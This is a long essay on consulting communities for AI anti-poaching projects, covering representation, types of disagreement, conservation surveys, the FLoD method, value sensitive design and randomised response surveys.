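Even a complete list of villages reveals little about what the people in them want. *Community in Conservation* describes how people became disillusioned with decades of intrusive conservation and planned development, and came to see a critical role for communities. In *Enchantment and Disenchantment* (1999), the political scientists Arun Agrawal and Clark Gibson argued that advocates of this role tended to idealise communities as small places with uniform populations and shared norms.

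Agrawal and Gibson questioned the idea that a community is a small, uniform group whose shared norms protect wildlife. A small settlement may struggle to manage animals that range far beyond it. People who share a village and a language can still differ in wealth, sex and power, and the more powerful can shape the rules to suit themselves. Shared norms may not favour conservation. Agrawal and Gibson recommended studying the various interests within a community, how people with those interests make decisions, and the institutions that constrain them. Designers who took this approach would spend less time asking what the community thinks about hunting and more time finding out who makes decisions about it and who can challenge those decisions.

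The hunting cases show that members of the same community can have different interests. Under a ban on elephant hunting, a young Waata man who needed a gift for a bride's family lost something that an old man didn't, while the woman who remembered the elephants' water holes had a reason to want elephants nearby. In the Pakistani ibex scheme, a household that gained from the permit money and cared little for the prestige of hunting might well have liked the scheme better than the hunters did.

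People in the same place can also have different reasons to care about wildlife, depending on their wealth and livelihood. Two common motives that hunters in Zimbabwe gave Zisadza and colleagues were unemployment and revenge for damage by animals. A villager with a steady wage and no crops or cattle would have neither. In north-east China, some villagers earn money by patrolling against snares that others set. These cases don't show how many people are on each side.

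Agrawal and Gibson's point can be taken too far. Some villages do largely agree, and a park authority that dislikes their answer could dismiss it by pointing out that every community is divided. Nations are divided too, and we don't usually conclude that nobody can speak for them.

### Who claims to speak for residents

A designer who arrives at a park will usually meet people who already claim to speak for those living around it. A chief, for example, may know every family and have authority over land. But if he inherited the position or owes it to the government, residents may find it hard to remove him, and he may favour his relatives or whoever brings money. Women and recent migrants may be unable to reach him.

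Elected councils have a considerable advantage because voters can remove them, but their boundaries seldom match the area that a project affects. If most voters live in a market town, the councillors can ignore the few hundred people beside the park, and the herders who pass through each year probably vote somewhere else. *Community in Conservation* includes a case titled "Participation without Representation", on chiefs, councils and forestry laws in the West African Sahel. That title would also describe any project that invites local leaders to a meeting and learns only what they want.

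In some places a conservancy committee manages wildlife on land that residents hold in common, often with income from tourism or hunting fees. Its members probably know more about the animals than the council does. They also have a reason to want more animals, and a farmer who has lost crops to elephants may not share it.

None of these bodies can easily speak for people who hunt illegally. A hunter who defends snaring at a public meeting is confessing to a crime, possibly in front of the rangers. The people with the most to lose from an anti-poaching system are therefore the least likely to have anyone speak openly for them, and their silence at a meeting does not mean they agree.

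### Charities as go-betweens

AI researchers most often reach a community through a charity or a similar organisation. In *Come to us first*, Lin, Karusala and colleagues (2024) studied these partnerships from the organisations' side. They wrote to 50 organisations, heard back from 14, and found more people by referral. Between August and October 2023 they interviewed 16 people who had worked on 14 AI projects at non-profits, international bodies and government services. The projects they describe covered topics such as crop prices, refugees and child malnutrition, and none concerned poaching.

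Only two of the 14 projects reached people in the field: a chatbot that answered farmers' questions and a platform for detecting misinformation during elections. Funders often chose the problem. One interviewee's organisation gave a technology company several ideas, and the company picked one that was not the organisation's priority. The work produced a publication and a model that nobody used, because the funding ended after three months. Another interviewee described building a humanitarian data platform around what the donor wanted to see, and warned that these platforms fail in the field because nobody else wants them in that form.

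The organisations gained something even from projects that failed. Some valued what they had learned, and others valued the publicity or the link with a famous university, which helped them apply for more grants. A charity can therefore have good reasons to support a project that does nothing for the people it serves, and may sincerely tell designers that the community is enthusiastic.

Lin and colleagues conclude that organisations should help to lead projects from the start, noting that in both successful projects the organisation had begun the work and helped to define the problem. Two successes are too few to show that this made the difference, especially since other organisations in the study also started projects that failed. The sample probably makes the field look more successful than it is, because the researchers looked for projects with a public profile. They also interviewed staff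 but not the farmers or refugees whom the staff served, so the study shows how little control an intermediary organisation may have, but not how well it represents the people it serves.

In *RelAItionship Building*, Kim, Balloli and colleagues (2025) studied the same partnerships from the researchers' side. The team included Elizabeth Bondi-Kelly, who was first author on *Envisioning Communities* under the name Elizabeth Bondi. They examined whom 37 AI projects that involved outsiders in some way had recruited, and how. Most had recruited either the people who would use the system or the people who produced its data. The researchers usually made the first approach themselves, most often through an organisation, but many papers omitted the details.

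In an anti-poaching project, rangers both use the system and produce its data. A team following the usual practice would find rangers through the park authority and talk to them, and could then call its work participatory.

Kim and colleagues also interviewed five AI researchers, all of whom relied heavily on personal contacts. One said that approaching strangers was harder but that staying "too close to home" meant hearing from the same people with the same interests. Another had a colleague who emailed dozens of local non-profits without finding a partner. A third left out one group because ethics approval and other arrangements could have added years to the study, but later thought even a small, biased sample would have been better than none. Kim and colleagues advise researchers to record who refused to take part or never replied, because silence can be a sign of distrust. Kim and colleagues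 approached only researchers they already knew of, so their five interviews are weak evidence of how common these problems are. The incentives the five described, such as short funding and the need to publish, are much the same as those Lin and colleagues heard about.

### When representatives disagree

Suppose a chief has agreed to cameras on a trail, the herders who use it object, and a charity reports that the community is in favour. The designers can begin by asking each of them whom they consulted, when, and whether the people they consulted could replace them. The charity may have consulted only the chief, in which case its report is not evidence that anyone else agrees.

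They can also let different groups speak on different issues. Goodin defends the principle that people should settle local matters locally, and that larger bodies should decide only matters that cross local boundaries. The herders might then have the main say about the trail during the weeks when they use it, while the council speaks on how the park shares its income. If a herder has a recognised right to use the trail, a majority of other residents cannot give up that right on the herder's behalf.

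Bondi and colleagues warn against relying on a vote, although it would be quick. In their example, most of a community favours a polluting factory, but the people who live beside the site bear the harm. No voting rule can settle how much weight a minority's objection should have, because that is a moral question. They prefer moderated discussion in which participants look for decisions everyone can reasonably accept. They cite vTaiwan, a Taiwanese programme that uses the online platform Pol.is to find common ground on new laws. Discussion might reveal that the chief wants protection from armed gangs and the herders mainly object to being photographed, so both could accept cameras that stay off during the grazing season.

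This depends on people being able to say what they think. Women may speak more freely without the chief in the room, and hunters will need to talk privately with someone who has no duty to report them. An online platform will miss anyone without a phone. If people still disagree, the project can leave out the disputed trail, go ahead only where people agree, and publish the objections alongside its results.

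Bondi and colleagues also want community representatives to have the power to end a project. If a community has rival representatives, the partners need to agree at the outset whether one representative can end the project alone. Otherwise, the designers can keep the project going by recognising the representative who supports it.

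## Disagreements about values, priorities, facts and trust

Designers can consult the right people and still misunderstand their answer. Suppose residents say they do not want the cameras. Some may see nothing wrong with hunting, while others may want it to stop but fear what the park will do with photographs of them. A strict rule about deleting photographs might satisfy the worried residents, but not those who think the hunters are in the right.

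A divergence occurs when designers and the community differ over values, priorities, facts or trust in a way that matters to the project. Bondi and colleagues give one example of a divergence over values, the elephant hunting case, and one over priorities, from public health. They also mention that the community may have no interest in the proposed system. Conservation research gives good reason to include disagreement about facts and distrust of the operator as well.

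### Values, priorities and lack of interest

People's values conflict when they would still disagree after settling the facts and compensating any losses. A Waata hunter who believed that Waaqa had given him the elephants to hunt would disagree in this way with a designer who thinks it wrong to kill them. The best evidence of such a conflict is that someone still objects when they have nothing to lose. The ibex hunters in Pakistan look like an example, but some of them had lost out under the scheme. Information and compensation seldom settle a conflict of values. Sometimes the two sides can accept the same narrow rule, such as sparing breeding females, for different reasons. Otherwise someone has to change their mind or give way.

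A difference in priorities leaves more room to bargain. A farmer may want elephants to survive but want a fence around the maize before anyone buys cameras. If the farmer would accept the cameras once the fence was up, the disagreement is about priorities, and the two sides can discuss the order of work, the budget or compensation.

People have no interest in a system when they would not use it and would not much mind if someone else did. Bondi and colleagues mention this case without giving an example, but a village whose only trouble with wildlife is elephants in its fields at night might well feel this way about a camera on a distant trail. Few villagers would come to the project's meetings or complain if it went ahead elsewhere. The designers could offer a different tool or leave the village alone.

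Lack of interest in a project often comes from different priorities, but people who share the designers' priorities can be uninterested too. A ranger who cares about elephants as much as any designer may already know where the snares are and so have no use for a risk map.

### Disagreement about facts

Designers and residents can also want the same thing and give it the same priority, but expect different results from the same measures. For example, they may disagree about whether rangers and cameras reduce poaching. Kuiper, Haussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Dehorning reduces rhino poaching*, studied 11 reserves in and around Kruger National Park, where poachers killed 1,985 rhinos between 2017 and 2023. For each three-month period, they compared a reserve's poaching rate with how heavily it used each of 11 measures, including rangers, tracking dogs and cameras. Only removing the rhinos'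 horns had a clear effect, while the plausible range for each of the other ten measures included no effect. In seven reserves that dehorned almost all their rhinos within a month or two, poaching fell by an estimated 78%, with a plausible range of 38% to 92%.

Those other measures did help rangers make more than 700 arrests, and cameras equipped with AI detected many poachers. Kuiper and colleagues suggest that poverty, corruption and weak courts cancelled out much of the benefit, since insiders tell poachers where the rangers and cameras are, and offenders often escape punishment. They also warn that the measures may have worked even if the data could not show it, because the reserves were not running an experiment. If managers sent more rangers to wherever poaching was worst, for instance, the comparison would understate how much the rangers helped. So a resident who says that cameras won't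 save the rhinos and a manager who disagrees both have a reasonable case. The study provides little evidence about people who snare antelope for meat, who may respond differently to the risk of arrest.

Whether elephants are declining depends on the region. *Survey-based inference of continental African elephant decline* (2024) estimates that elephant numbers fell by an average of 77% across the sites studied, with forest elephants down by more than 90% and savannah elephants by 70%. But according to allAfrica's *Africa's Elephants Have Been in Dramatic Decline for 50 Years*, numbers were stable or rising at half the sites in southern Africa, and grew strongly in Botswana and Zimbabwe. A charity that quotes the continental average to a farmer near Botswana's Chobe National Park, where growing herds are causing problems, will seem unfamiliar with local conditions.

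Better counting can also mislead people. IUCN's *DNA methods help uncover further African forest elephants* reports that a new survey found many more forest elephants than were estimated in 2016, although the species is still declining. A resident who heard only the new total could reasonably conclude that the elephants had recovered.

The alternatives that residents might prefer to cameras are no better tested. In *First line of defence?*, Booker and Roe (2017) found 49 projects that had tried to reduce illegal wildlife trade by working with communities, through measures such as jobs as guards, tourism income or help with crop damage. Only 26 reported whether they had worked, and 19 of those reported at least partial success. Only seven of the 26 explained how they had measured the result.

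A disagreement is probably about facts if each side can name a finding that would change its mind. The two sides can then agree on what to count and count it together. This may take years where poaching is rare or records are poor, and the project may have to decide before it has an answer.

### Distrust of the operator

Residents distrust an operator when they believe it won't keep its promises or will use the system for a purpose it hasn't disclosed. This is partly a disagreement about facts, but the operator can't settle it by publishing more figures, because residents don't trust the operator to report them accurately.

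Communities may have good reason to distrust a conservation project. *Ending Wildlife Trafficking* (Hübschle and Shearing, 2018) reports that South African communities gained access to graves, water, medicinal plants and grazing in protected areas after apartheid, then lost some of that access during the rhino crisis. Park authorities explained that rangers could not tell legitimate visitors from poachers. A camera can't tell them apart either. In Mozambique, the government set aside land for villagers it wanted to move out of Limpopo National Park, then gave it to a sugarcane and ethanol investor. Someone who had lived through this could value elephants, believe that cameras work, and still refuse the cameras.

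Operators do not always trust their own staff. The reserves that Kuiper and colleagues studied carried out 5,562 polygraph tests and dismissed 129 employees who failed. Polygraphs are unreliable evidence of guilt, but the reserves clearly took the danger of collusion seriously. A villager who worries about which employee will see the pictures has a concern that the managers share.

If distrust is the obstacle, residents should be willing to accept the same cameras under someone else's control. The project could let a person they choose hold the pictures, or pay an outside body to check how rangers use them. It could also start by keeping a smaller promise to build trust.

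### Five meanings of one sentence

Someone who says "We do not want these cameras" could be expressing any of the five kinds of disagreement. The table gives a follow-up question for each.

| Kind of divergence | What the speaker may mean | Follow-up question | Answer that supports this reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposed values | Hunting elephants is not wrong, and nobody should help to stop it. | If the park made up for everything you would lose, should people still be free to hunt? | Yes, the hunting is right in itself. |
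| Different priorities | We want elephants, but our fields come first. | If the park dealt with the crop damage first, would you accept the cameras? | Yes, in that order. |
| No interest | The cameras are no use to us. | Would you mind if rangers put them where you never go and asked nothing of you? | No, do as you like. |
| Facts | The cameras won't stop poachers, or the elephants are not in danger. | What would you have to see to change your mind? | Fewer carcasses, or a count we took part in. |
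| Distrust | The park will use the pictures against us. | Would you accept the same cameras if someone you chose kept the pictures? | Yes, if we can choose. |

It makes sense to ask about trust early. A farmer who doesn't believe the park will build a fence can't say much about what would happen once it was built, and may reject the whole bargain in a way that sounds like a conflict of values. Several of the questions could also sound like an offer, so people may agree in the hope of getting the fence. Someone who hunts illegally may not answer any of the questions truthfully, so researchers have developed indirect ways of asking.

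A person can have more than one objection, so a designer should ask all five questions even if the first answer seems to explain everything. If a resident both distrusts the park and thinks hunting is right, new rules about photographs will remove only the distrust.

### How distant and local people rank animals

Mokgweetsi Masisi, then president of Botswana, claimed that Europeans valued the lives of wild animals over those of African people. Mutinhima, Sibanda and colleagues (2025), in *International disparities in conservation priorities*, found surprisingly little data to test such a claim, so they surveyed 3,834 people in ten groups between October 2022 and September 2023. Five groups, surveyed in person, lived in wildlife-rich rural areas: Mau and Magadi in Kenya, Hwange and Kariba in Zimbabwe, and a group of wildlife management areas in northern Tanzania. The other five, surveyed online,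 lived in urban sub-Saharan Africa and in rural and urban parts of the United Kingdom and the United States.

The main question was whether people's or wild animals' interests should come first when they conflict. Respondents chose one of five answers, ranging from strongly prioritising people to strongly prioritising animals. The analysis excluded "don't know" answers, leaving 3,571 responses, and controlled for age, gender and education.

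Overall, respondents who lived farther from wildlife gave animals higher priority. The largest gap was between rural Britain and Tanzania, at 3.27 (standard error 0.22) on the statistical model's scale, not the five-point answer scale. If the model took the usual logistic form, the odds of an answer nearer the animals' end of the scale were about 26 times as high for a rural Briton as for a comparable Tanzanian. Urban Africans answered more like Britons and Americans than like most rural Africans, so distance from wildlife explained the pattern better than a division between Africa and the West.

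A second question was whether the interests of individual animals or of groups of animals should come first. People in Kariba leaned furthest towards groups and people in British cities furthest towards individuals, with a gap of 3.26 on the model's scale. The difference matters for hunting because someone who cares mainly about the herd may accept the killing of one elephant, while someone else finds it unforgivable.

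The rural African groups also differed from one another, much more than the distant groups did. Magadi and Mau are about 300 km apart by road, yet respondents there gave significantly different answers to both questions. Most respondents in Magadi and in Tanzania were Maasai, but those two groups also differed. Consulting one Maasai community would therefore give a designer a poor basis for guessing what another wanted.

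People could also give the same answer for different reasons. In Tanzania, 97% of respondents chose the neutral answer on individuals and groups. At later meetings, residents suggested this was because all animals have a right to exist, so choosing between them would interfere with God's work. An analyst who saw only the answers might have concluded that respondents were indifferent.

Mau is the most useful case for designers. Its respondents, mostly Ogiek, ranked animals about as high as Britons and Americans did. From the survey alone, designers would expect residents to welcome an anti-poaching project. But the Ogiek have a long-running dispute with the Kenya Wildlife Service over access to the Mau Forest, so residents might refuse a project run by the service. Designers would not learn the reason by asking residents how much they value animals.

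The survey has some weaknesses. People may answer differently online and face to face, and only distant respondents answered online. About three quarters of the urban Africans had attended college or university, while about three quarters of the people in Magadi had no formal education. Mutinhima and colleagues found no significant effect of education, but when the groups differ this much, it is hard to separate education from place. The question was about priorities, but respondents may have had different facts in mind, since someone in a British village is unlikely to have lost a harvest to an elephant. Even so, the method alone is unlikely to explain a gap as large as the one between rural Britain and Tanzania.

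### Why people hunt illegally around Ugandan parks

Two of the parks where researchers tested PAWS are in Uganda, and research there gives some idea of why people set snares. In *Wildlife crime*, Harrison, Roe and colleagues (2015) reviewed published and unpublished studies and interviewed park managers and other specialists. They found evidence that wildlife crime, which includes cutting wood as well as hunting, has five main causes: basic needs, profit, a sense of injustice, cultural tradition and political influence. They warn that people often cite poverty as a cause when it is not necessarily one.

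Several of these motives correspond to a kind of disagreement. People who hunt because their household has no food may disagree with park managers only about priorities. Those who hunt out of tradition are more likely to disagree with them about values. Some hot springs, medicinal plants and other culturally important resources survive only inside the parks, so people may have to break the law to reach them. Politicians promise access to the parks to win votes, which could lead residents and rangers to disagree about what the rules are or soon will be.

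The sense of injustice has two main sources. Wild animals destroy crops and livestock, and the authorities do not respond or pay compensation. The benefits of the park also tend to go to the local elite instead of the poorest people, who lose the most from it. Some residents react by killing the animal that did the damage, and others kill wild animals indiscriminately. Around Bwindi Impenetrable National Park, some people thought tourism money was shared so unfairly that it drove them to further crime. A disagreement about priorities that money might have settled can turn into distrust when the money goes to the wrong people.

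In a separate study at Bwindi, *Profiling unauthorized natural resource users for better targeting of conservation interventions*, Harrison, Baker and colleagues (2015) tried to establish who was using the park without permission and what would stop them. Law enforcement ranked highest overall as a deterrent, although some communities put the benefits of development projects first. The researchers recommended helping the poorest people in remote areas and near the park boundary, and dealing with crop raiding.

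Designers should be careful about inferring people's objections to a project from their motives for hunting. A man may hunt because he is hungry and oppose a camera because he is afraid of prison. He may also give a researcher whichever reason sounds most forgivable. *Understanding complex drivers of wildlife crime to design effective conservation interventions* (2019), a study of communities around two Ugandan parks, used indirect questions about such behaviour and warned that simple explanations of illegal wildlife use often leave out its complexity.

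### Rhinos and their neighbours

Hübschle and Shearing studied similar resentments in southern Africa. Hübschle did fieldwork in Namibia, Mozambique and South Africa in 2013 and 2014 and returned in each of the next three years. She spoke to people living in or near protected areas, convicted poachers and traffickers, officials and charity staff. Residents of the affected communities felt that conservationists and the state valued the lives of wild animals above those of rural Black people.

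One participant in a focus group near Kruger observed that the rhino had its own doctor, policeman, helicopter and land, and added, "If the rhino goes extinct tomorrow, maybe we can finally get these things." The remark is mostly a complaint about priorities rather than hostility to rhinos, because the speaker wants a doctor and a policeman. It also relies on the doubtful assumption that the money spent on rhinos would otherwise go to the community. Much of that money comes from donors who want to save rhinos, and they would be unlikely to spend it on a clinic if the rhinos were gone. A designer who heard only a clash of values would miss these disagreements about priorities and facts.

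Other people who live with rhinos see them very differently. Lazarus Hoxobeb, a headman in a Namibian conservancy, told a rhino charity that the animals were important for the economy and for young people's future.

Hübschle and Shearing relied on interviews and group discussions, so their evidence doesn't show how common each view is. Two of the people they quote as complaining that rhinos are valued more than Black people are a horn trafficker and the politician Julius Malema, who both had something to gain from saying so. But the complaint also came up repeatedly in interviews and focus groups in South Africa and Mozambique. Mutinhima and colleagues' survey suggests that it has some basis, at least about people who live far away, although people can put animals' interests first in a conflict without thinking an animal's life is worth more than a person's.

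### People who value elephants and protect a poacher

Many communities shield poachers from the law, according to Hübschle and Shearing. Some of the people who shield them may still want poaching to stop.

A woman might like having elephants nearby even though her son hunts them. Mothers and wives in the focus groups were deeply worried about poaching because a son or husband might die or go to prison. Such a woman might be glad if her son stopped hunting and still lie to the rangers who came looking for him. To find out why, a designer could ask whether she would report a stranger, and whether she would report her son if he faced a fine instead of being shot or imprisoned. If she would do both, she objects to the punishment and not to protecting elephants. The project could discuss the punishment with her, although the designers don't control the courts.

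If she would never report her son, whatever the penalty, the case fits the scheme less well. Most designers would also rank their own son above elephants, so the two sides may have the same values and even the same priorities, and differ only in whose family would suffer. Hübschle and Shearing report that deaths and arrests of relatives had turned residents against the park's management, so a patrol that catches her son could also add distrust to a disagreement that began without it.

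Suppose a farmer protects a poacher because elephants ate his maize and the park paid him nothing. If he would report the poacher once he was paid, his objection was about the loss. If he would wait to see whether the park paid again the following year, he does not trust the park. He may also believe that the poacher keeps elephants off his land, which is a question of fact. Or he may say that the park should have paid years ago and that he owes it no help now. That would be a disagreement about values, but it would concern fairness rather than elephants, so designers who ask only what he thinks of hunting would not discover it.

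Some people who protect poachers may not disagree with the designers. Hübschle and Shearing met residents who were afraid of outsiders, and others who had been threatened or told to ignore poaching. A frightened neighbour might welcome a hidden camera because it could alert the rangers without anyone having to inform, while the hunter's mother might have good reason to oppose it.

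## Methods for finding out where designers and a community differ

Designers who ask residents directly what they have against a project may get a polite answer or none. First Line of Defence (FLoD) is a method for addressing this problem in anti-poaching projects. The International Institute for Environment and Development (IIED), a research organisation based in London, and the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) launched it with partners in 2016. They did so because, according to IIED's *Local communities*, efforts against the illegal wildlife trade depend on the support of people living near the animals, but those running the efforts rarely ask these people what they think.

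FLoD compares the designers' theory of change with the community's. A theory of change is a written account of how a project's actions should lead to its goal, with the assumptions behind each step. For example, the designers might expect that if they train villagers as scouts, the scouts will report poachers, rangers will arrest the poachers, and fewer people will poach. This works only if, among other things, scouts are willing to report their own relatives. An independent team writes down each theory separately, then brings the two sides together to compare them.

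### Costs, benefits and four pathways

Dublin, Roe and Skinner (2019), in a presentation also called *Local Communities*, give the "basic equation" behind the method. People have reason to protect wildlife when

benefits of conserving wildlife − costs of conserving it > benefits of illegal trade − costs of illegal trade.

FLoD sorts a project's actions into four pathways for shifting this balance. Pathway A deters people from taking part in illegal trade, for example by training community scouts or reviving traditional punishments. Pathway B increases the benefits of looking after wildlife, such as tourism income. Pathway C reduces people's losses from living with wild animals, through compensation or ways of keeping the animals out of fields. Pathway D helps people earn money in ways unrelated to wildlife, so they don't need income from poaching.

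Patrol software and camera traps belong almost entirely to pathway A. A team that builds them has already decided that this pathway matters most, perhaps without noticing the others.

The equation describes a choice as weighing gains against losses. It can include intangible benefits such as pride in having elephants nearby, but it doesn't represent well the belief that hunting is right in itself. A Waata hunter who thought that Waaqa had given him the elephants would have to count that belief as a benefit of poaching, as if a large enough payment could replace it.

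### The seven steps

*Local communities* (Skinner, Dublin and colleagues, 2018) explains how to run the exercise. The team first defines the community, checks that FLoD is feasible and visits the site. The guide lists more than a dozen conditions, and failing almost any of them rules out the method. Valuable wildlife must be under threat from illegal trade, the area must be safe, the interpreter must be independent of both sides, and the team must have a room it can darken for a projector. The designers must also be willing to change their project in response to the findings, because otherwise the exercise would only take up residents' time.

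The second step is a two-day workshop where the team, the designers and community representatives plan the work. They decide how to divide residents into focus groups, which should at least separate men from women and younger people from older ones.

Third, the team spends a day interviewing the designers, who rate how far they agree with a list of assumptions (50 in the standard version), from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The team uses the answers to draw a diagram of the designers' theory, with wider columns for the pathways the designers emphasise, and asks them to check it. If several organisations designed the project, each gets its own diagram. Separate diagrams would suit an AI project, because the computer scientists, the park authority and the funder may all expect different things from the same camera.

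The fourth step takes the longest. Each focus group has at most 15 people and spends about six hours going through the designers' assumptions in the local language. The group must agree on one score for each statement, and can negotiate by moving toy elephants and lions, which stand for positive and negative answers. The team then shows the group its scores so that people can correct them. Next, the group divides about 30 beads among the four pathways to show where efforts against illegal trade should go. Since 30 is not divisible by four, the group can't avoid the choice by giving each pathway the same number. Up to 30 people from the focus groups then meet to discuss the differences between the groups and divide the beads again. The team also interviews people with special knowledge, such as lodge staff or law-enforcement officers, to check what it has heard.

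In the fifth step, designers and residents attend a workshop, usually two days long, to check both theories, discuss where they differ and recommend changes. The sixth step is to publish the lessons. In the seventh, the designers adjust the project and monitor whether poaching changes.

The times that Skinner and colleagues suggest add up to roughly a working month for at least two people, not counting travel, for one designer, one community and four focus groups. They want the team to be independent so that residents can speak freely, but they let the designers observe the whole-community meeting, and the local organisation that helps select participants may be the designers' own. A resident who thinks the project is a mistake could reasonably be cautious in both situations.

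### A split over fair penalties

Suppose a project produces these invented scores.

| Assumption | Designers | Older men | Young men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-I7: "Existing formal sanctions are fair" | 5 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| A-I5: Residents will act against illegal trade within their own community | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| C-R2: People who lose less to wild animals will resent them less | 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

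The community's scores for A-I7 are 5, 1 and 5. The average is 3.7, which looks like mild agreement, although nobody gave a score near it. Skinner and colleagues use the same pattern of scores as an example of a significant difference that the groups should discuss.

The young men's score of 1 still needs explaining. They may think hunting should not be a crime, which would be a difference over values. They may think prison is too harsh for a first offence, or that rangers arrest the poor and leave the organisers alone. They could even think the penalties are too light. The designers can use the score to decide where to ask questions, but they need the discussion notes to find out what the disagreement is about.

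The women think the penalties are fair but doubt that residents will enforce the law against one another. Like the poacher's mother, they may accept the law and still be unwilling to report a son. A project that relied on tip-offs would have to rethink that part of its plan, even though these women don't object to its aim.

On C-R2, every group of residents is more confident than the designers that preventing crop damage would reduce hostility to elephants. This is a disagreement about facts, and the project could test it by protecting some fields first.

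None of the 50 standard assumptions mentions photographs or personal data. The method allows additions, but the designers of a camera project would have to think of their own, such as "Rangers will use pictures of people only to look for poachers."

### What the Kenyan pilots found

IIED and IUCN tested FLoD at three sites in southern Kenya where Maasai herders live alongside wildlife. Kilitome, beside Amboseli National Park, covers 24 square kilometres, and Olderkesi, on the edge of the Masai Mara reserve, covers 28. Shompole-Olkiramatian, in the southern Rift Valley, has 450 square kilometres of conserved land and about 16,000 people. According to IIED's *First Line of Defence (FLoD)*, IIED and IUCN worked together at the first two sites, and IUCN ran the test at the third.

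Dublin and colleagues report that residents supported all four pathways, but that very similar communities emphasised different ones and views varied with age and sex. People accepted law enforcement as long as the authorities worked in partnership with them. They generally thought heavy penalties were fair, so A-I7 mostly held. But they objected strongly that the government responded faster and more forcefully to poaching and revenge killings than to the deaths, injuries and losses that wild animals caused. The score for A-I7 alone would not have revealed this grievance.

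Residents also cared more about keeping the ecosystem healthy than about poaching. The bead exercise might easily have missed this difference in priorities, because it covers only how to reach the standard diagram's goal, which is to reduce pressure from illegal trade. The team may change the goal when it draws the community's diagram, but residents have to raise the matter themselves.

People Not Poaching's *Kilitome Conservancy* describes views at that site under the same four headings. Landowners there lease their land to a conservation company that the African Wildlife Foundation and a tourist lodge set up with the community. The lodge funds a team of community scouts. Residents said they completely agreed with enforcing the poaching laws and would report anyone, including their neighbours. But many did not trust the state's enforcement agencies, perhaps partly because of old grievances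 over the creation of Amboseli. They felt strongly that the Kenya Wildlife Service and the county government should pay the scouts, since those bodies benefited most from the scouts' work.

Tourism had also brought in much less than people expected. Some warned that if the harm from wildlife kept growing and the benefits stayed low, residents might leave the agreement and start ignoring outside poachers. So residents' support for enforcement depended partly on an agreement they thought was going badly.

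IUCN's *Initiative ready for scale up* (2019) reports that, at a meeting in Nairobi in January 2019, two project partners described what they had changed. Calvin Cottar, who owns the safari company behind the Olderkesi project, said that FLoD had brought in influential residents, especially women and young people, and that the company had adjusted its programme to include them. John Kamanga, who directs the landowners' association at Shompole-Olkiramatian, said that residents' views on incentives had helped shape its five-year strategy. Neither gave figures for poaching, and IUCN offers no comparable example from Kilitome.

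Cottar also said that the entire community was now on board. The conservancy pays landowners to protect wildlife (Cottar 2015, *Olderkesi Wildlife Conservancy, Kenya*), so some support would not be surprising. But Kirigia (2021, *Expectations of Progress on an Indigenous Frontier*) studied Olderkesi while its common land was being divided into private plots and the conservancy was taking shape. It may have been hard then to tell support for the conservancy from hopes about land.

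The pilots are good evidence that FLoD can reveal differences that designers had missed, but weak evidence that acting on those differences reduces poaching, since partners reported the changes at a meeting about expanding the method. The team was also not fully independent, because the UK government's page for the pilot grant, *Strengthening local community engagement in combating illegal wildlife trade*, lists Cottar's company and the Big Life Foundation, the local partner at Kilitome, among the project's partners. The grant of £218,666 over two years also paid for developing the method, so later users should need much less.

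When IUCN and IIED published *Local Communities* (2021), a revised guide, practitioners had tested FLoD only on existing projects and high-value trade such as ivory. IUCN and IIED thought it would also work for bushmeat and new projects. Both uses matter for patrol software, which mostly finds snares and is easiest to change before it is built. They also warned that FLoD is not for beginners, so most computer scientists would have to hire someone to run it.

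### Value sensitive design and a camera trap

FLoD starts from a project's plan, so it may miss unplanned effects of the technology. Value sensitive design, which Batya Friedman began developing in the 1990s, pays more attention to these. Designers identify the people a system affects and the values at stake, study what those people think and do, and examine how particular features of the system help or harm those values, moving back and forth between the three tasks. In *The Envisioning Cards* (2012), Friedman and David Hendry added prompts about what happens when people use a system for years and when it becomes widespread.

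The designers list a camera trap's direct stakeholders (rangers and managers) and its indirect ones (herders, women collecting firewood, children, hunters, and perhaps a villager on the way to tell the rangers about a hunter). They then ask which values the camera affects for each group. A ranger may value safety, because a picture shows how many armed people are ahead. A woman who washes at a stream near the trail may value privacy. The informer has reason to value both, since a picture of the meeting could be dangerous if the wrong person saw it.

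Next, the designers consider how the risks of keeping a photograph could change over time. A photograph of a man with a goat is harmless until the park closes the trail to herders, when it becomes a record of where he used to graze his goat. A new manager may keep pictures that the old one promised to delete, and better software may later identify faces that nobody could recognise at the time.

One camera shows who used one trail, but two hundred cameras feeding a shared platform could show where a family goes, whom they visit and when their house is empty. A village might reasonably accept the single camera and refuse the network, so the designers should ask about both.

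Residents' answers can change the design. Designers usually learn more by showing residents different versions of the camera system and asking which they would accept than by asking whether they value privacy. One version could delete pictures of people unless a ranger confirms a threat within an hour. Another could blur faces before sending a picture, although that would make the picture less useful for identifying poachers.

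The main weakness of value sensitive design is that it does not settle which value should take priority when values conflict. The philosopher Noëmi Manders-Huits argued in *What Values in Design?* (2011) that it needs an ethical theory to deal with such trade-offs, and that it lacks a clear method for identifying stakeholders. A team could also fill in the whole list of values from an office in another country. The list would then record the designers' guesses about the community, which the method should test.

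### Why people hide hunting, and what a die can do

Every method described so far depends on what people are willing to say. Hunters have as much reason to keep quiet in a focus group as at a public meeting, because their neighbours are listening. An interviewer who arrives in a park vehicle looks like park staff.

Other people tell visitors what the visitors seem to want to hear, out of politeness or because a project might bring jobs. Skinner and colleagues therefore warn teams not to raise hopes of future projects when they first visit. The promise at Kilitome to report anyone, even a neighbour, calls for some care, because the lease that brings residents money also bans illegal hunting, and few people would tell a workshop that they planned to protect a poacher. Those who made the promise may well have meant it, but people who didn't would probably have said the same.

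The randomised response technique, which Stanley Warner introduced in 1965, lets people answer a sensitive question without revealing their behaviour. In one version, the interviewer asks, "Have you set a snare in the park in the past year?" The respondent rolls a die that the interviewer cannot see. They must say "yes" on a 1 and "no" on a 6, and answer truthfully on any other number. A "yes" might therefore come from someone who set a snare or from someone who rolled a 1.

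The interviewer cannot tell which, but can estimate the share of hunters in the whole group. If p is that share, then

share of "yes" answers = 1/6 + (4/6) × p.

If 30% of people say yes, then

p = (0.30 − 1/6) ÷ (4/6) = 0.20, or 20%.

With 600 respondents, about 100 would roll a 1 and have to say yes, 100 would roll a 6 and have to say no, and 400 would tell the truth. Since 180 people said yes in all, about 80 of them were among the 400 telling the truth, or 20%.

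The protection makes the estimate less precise. With 600 people, the margin of error is about 5.5 percentage points, compared with about 3 if everyone had answered a direct question honestly. Matching that precision would take about three times as many respondents. The larger sample is worthwhile if fear would otherwise make most hunters say no, but probably not for a question that people don't mind answering.

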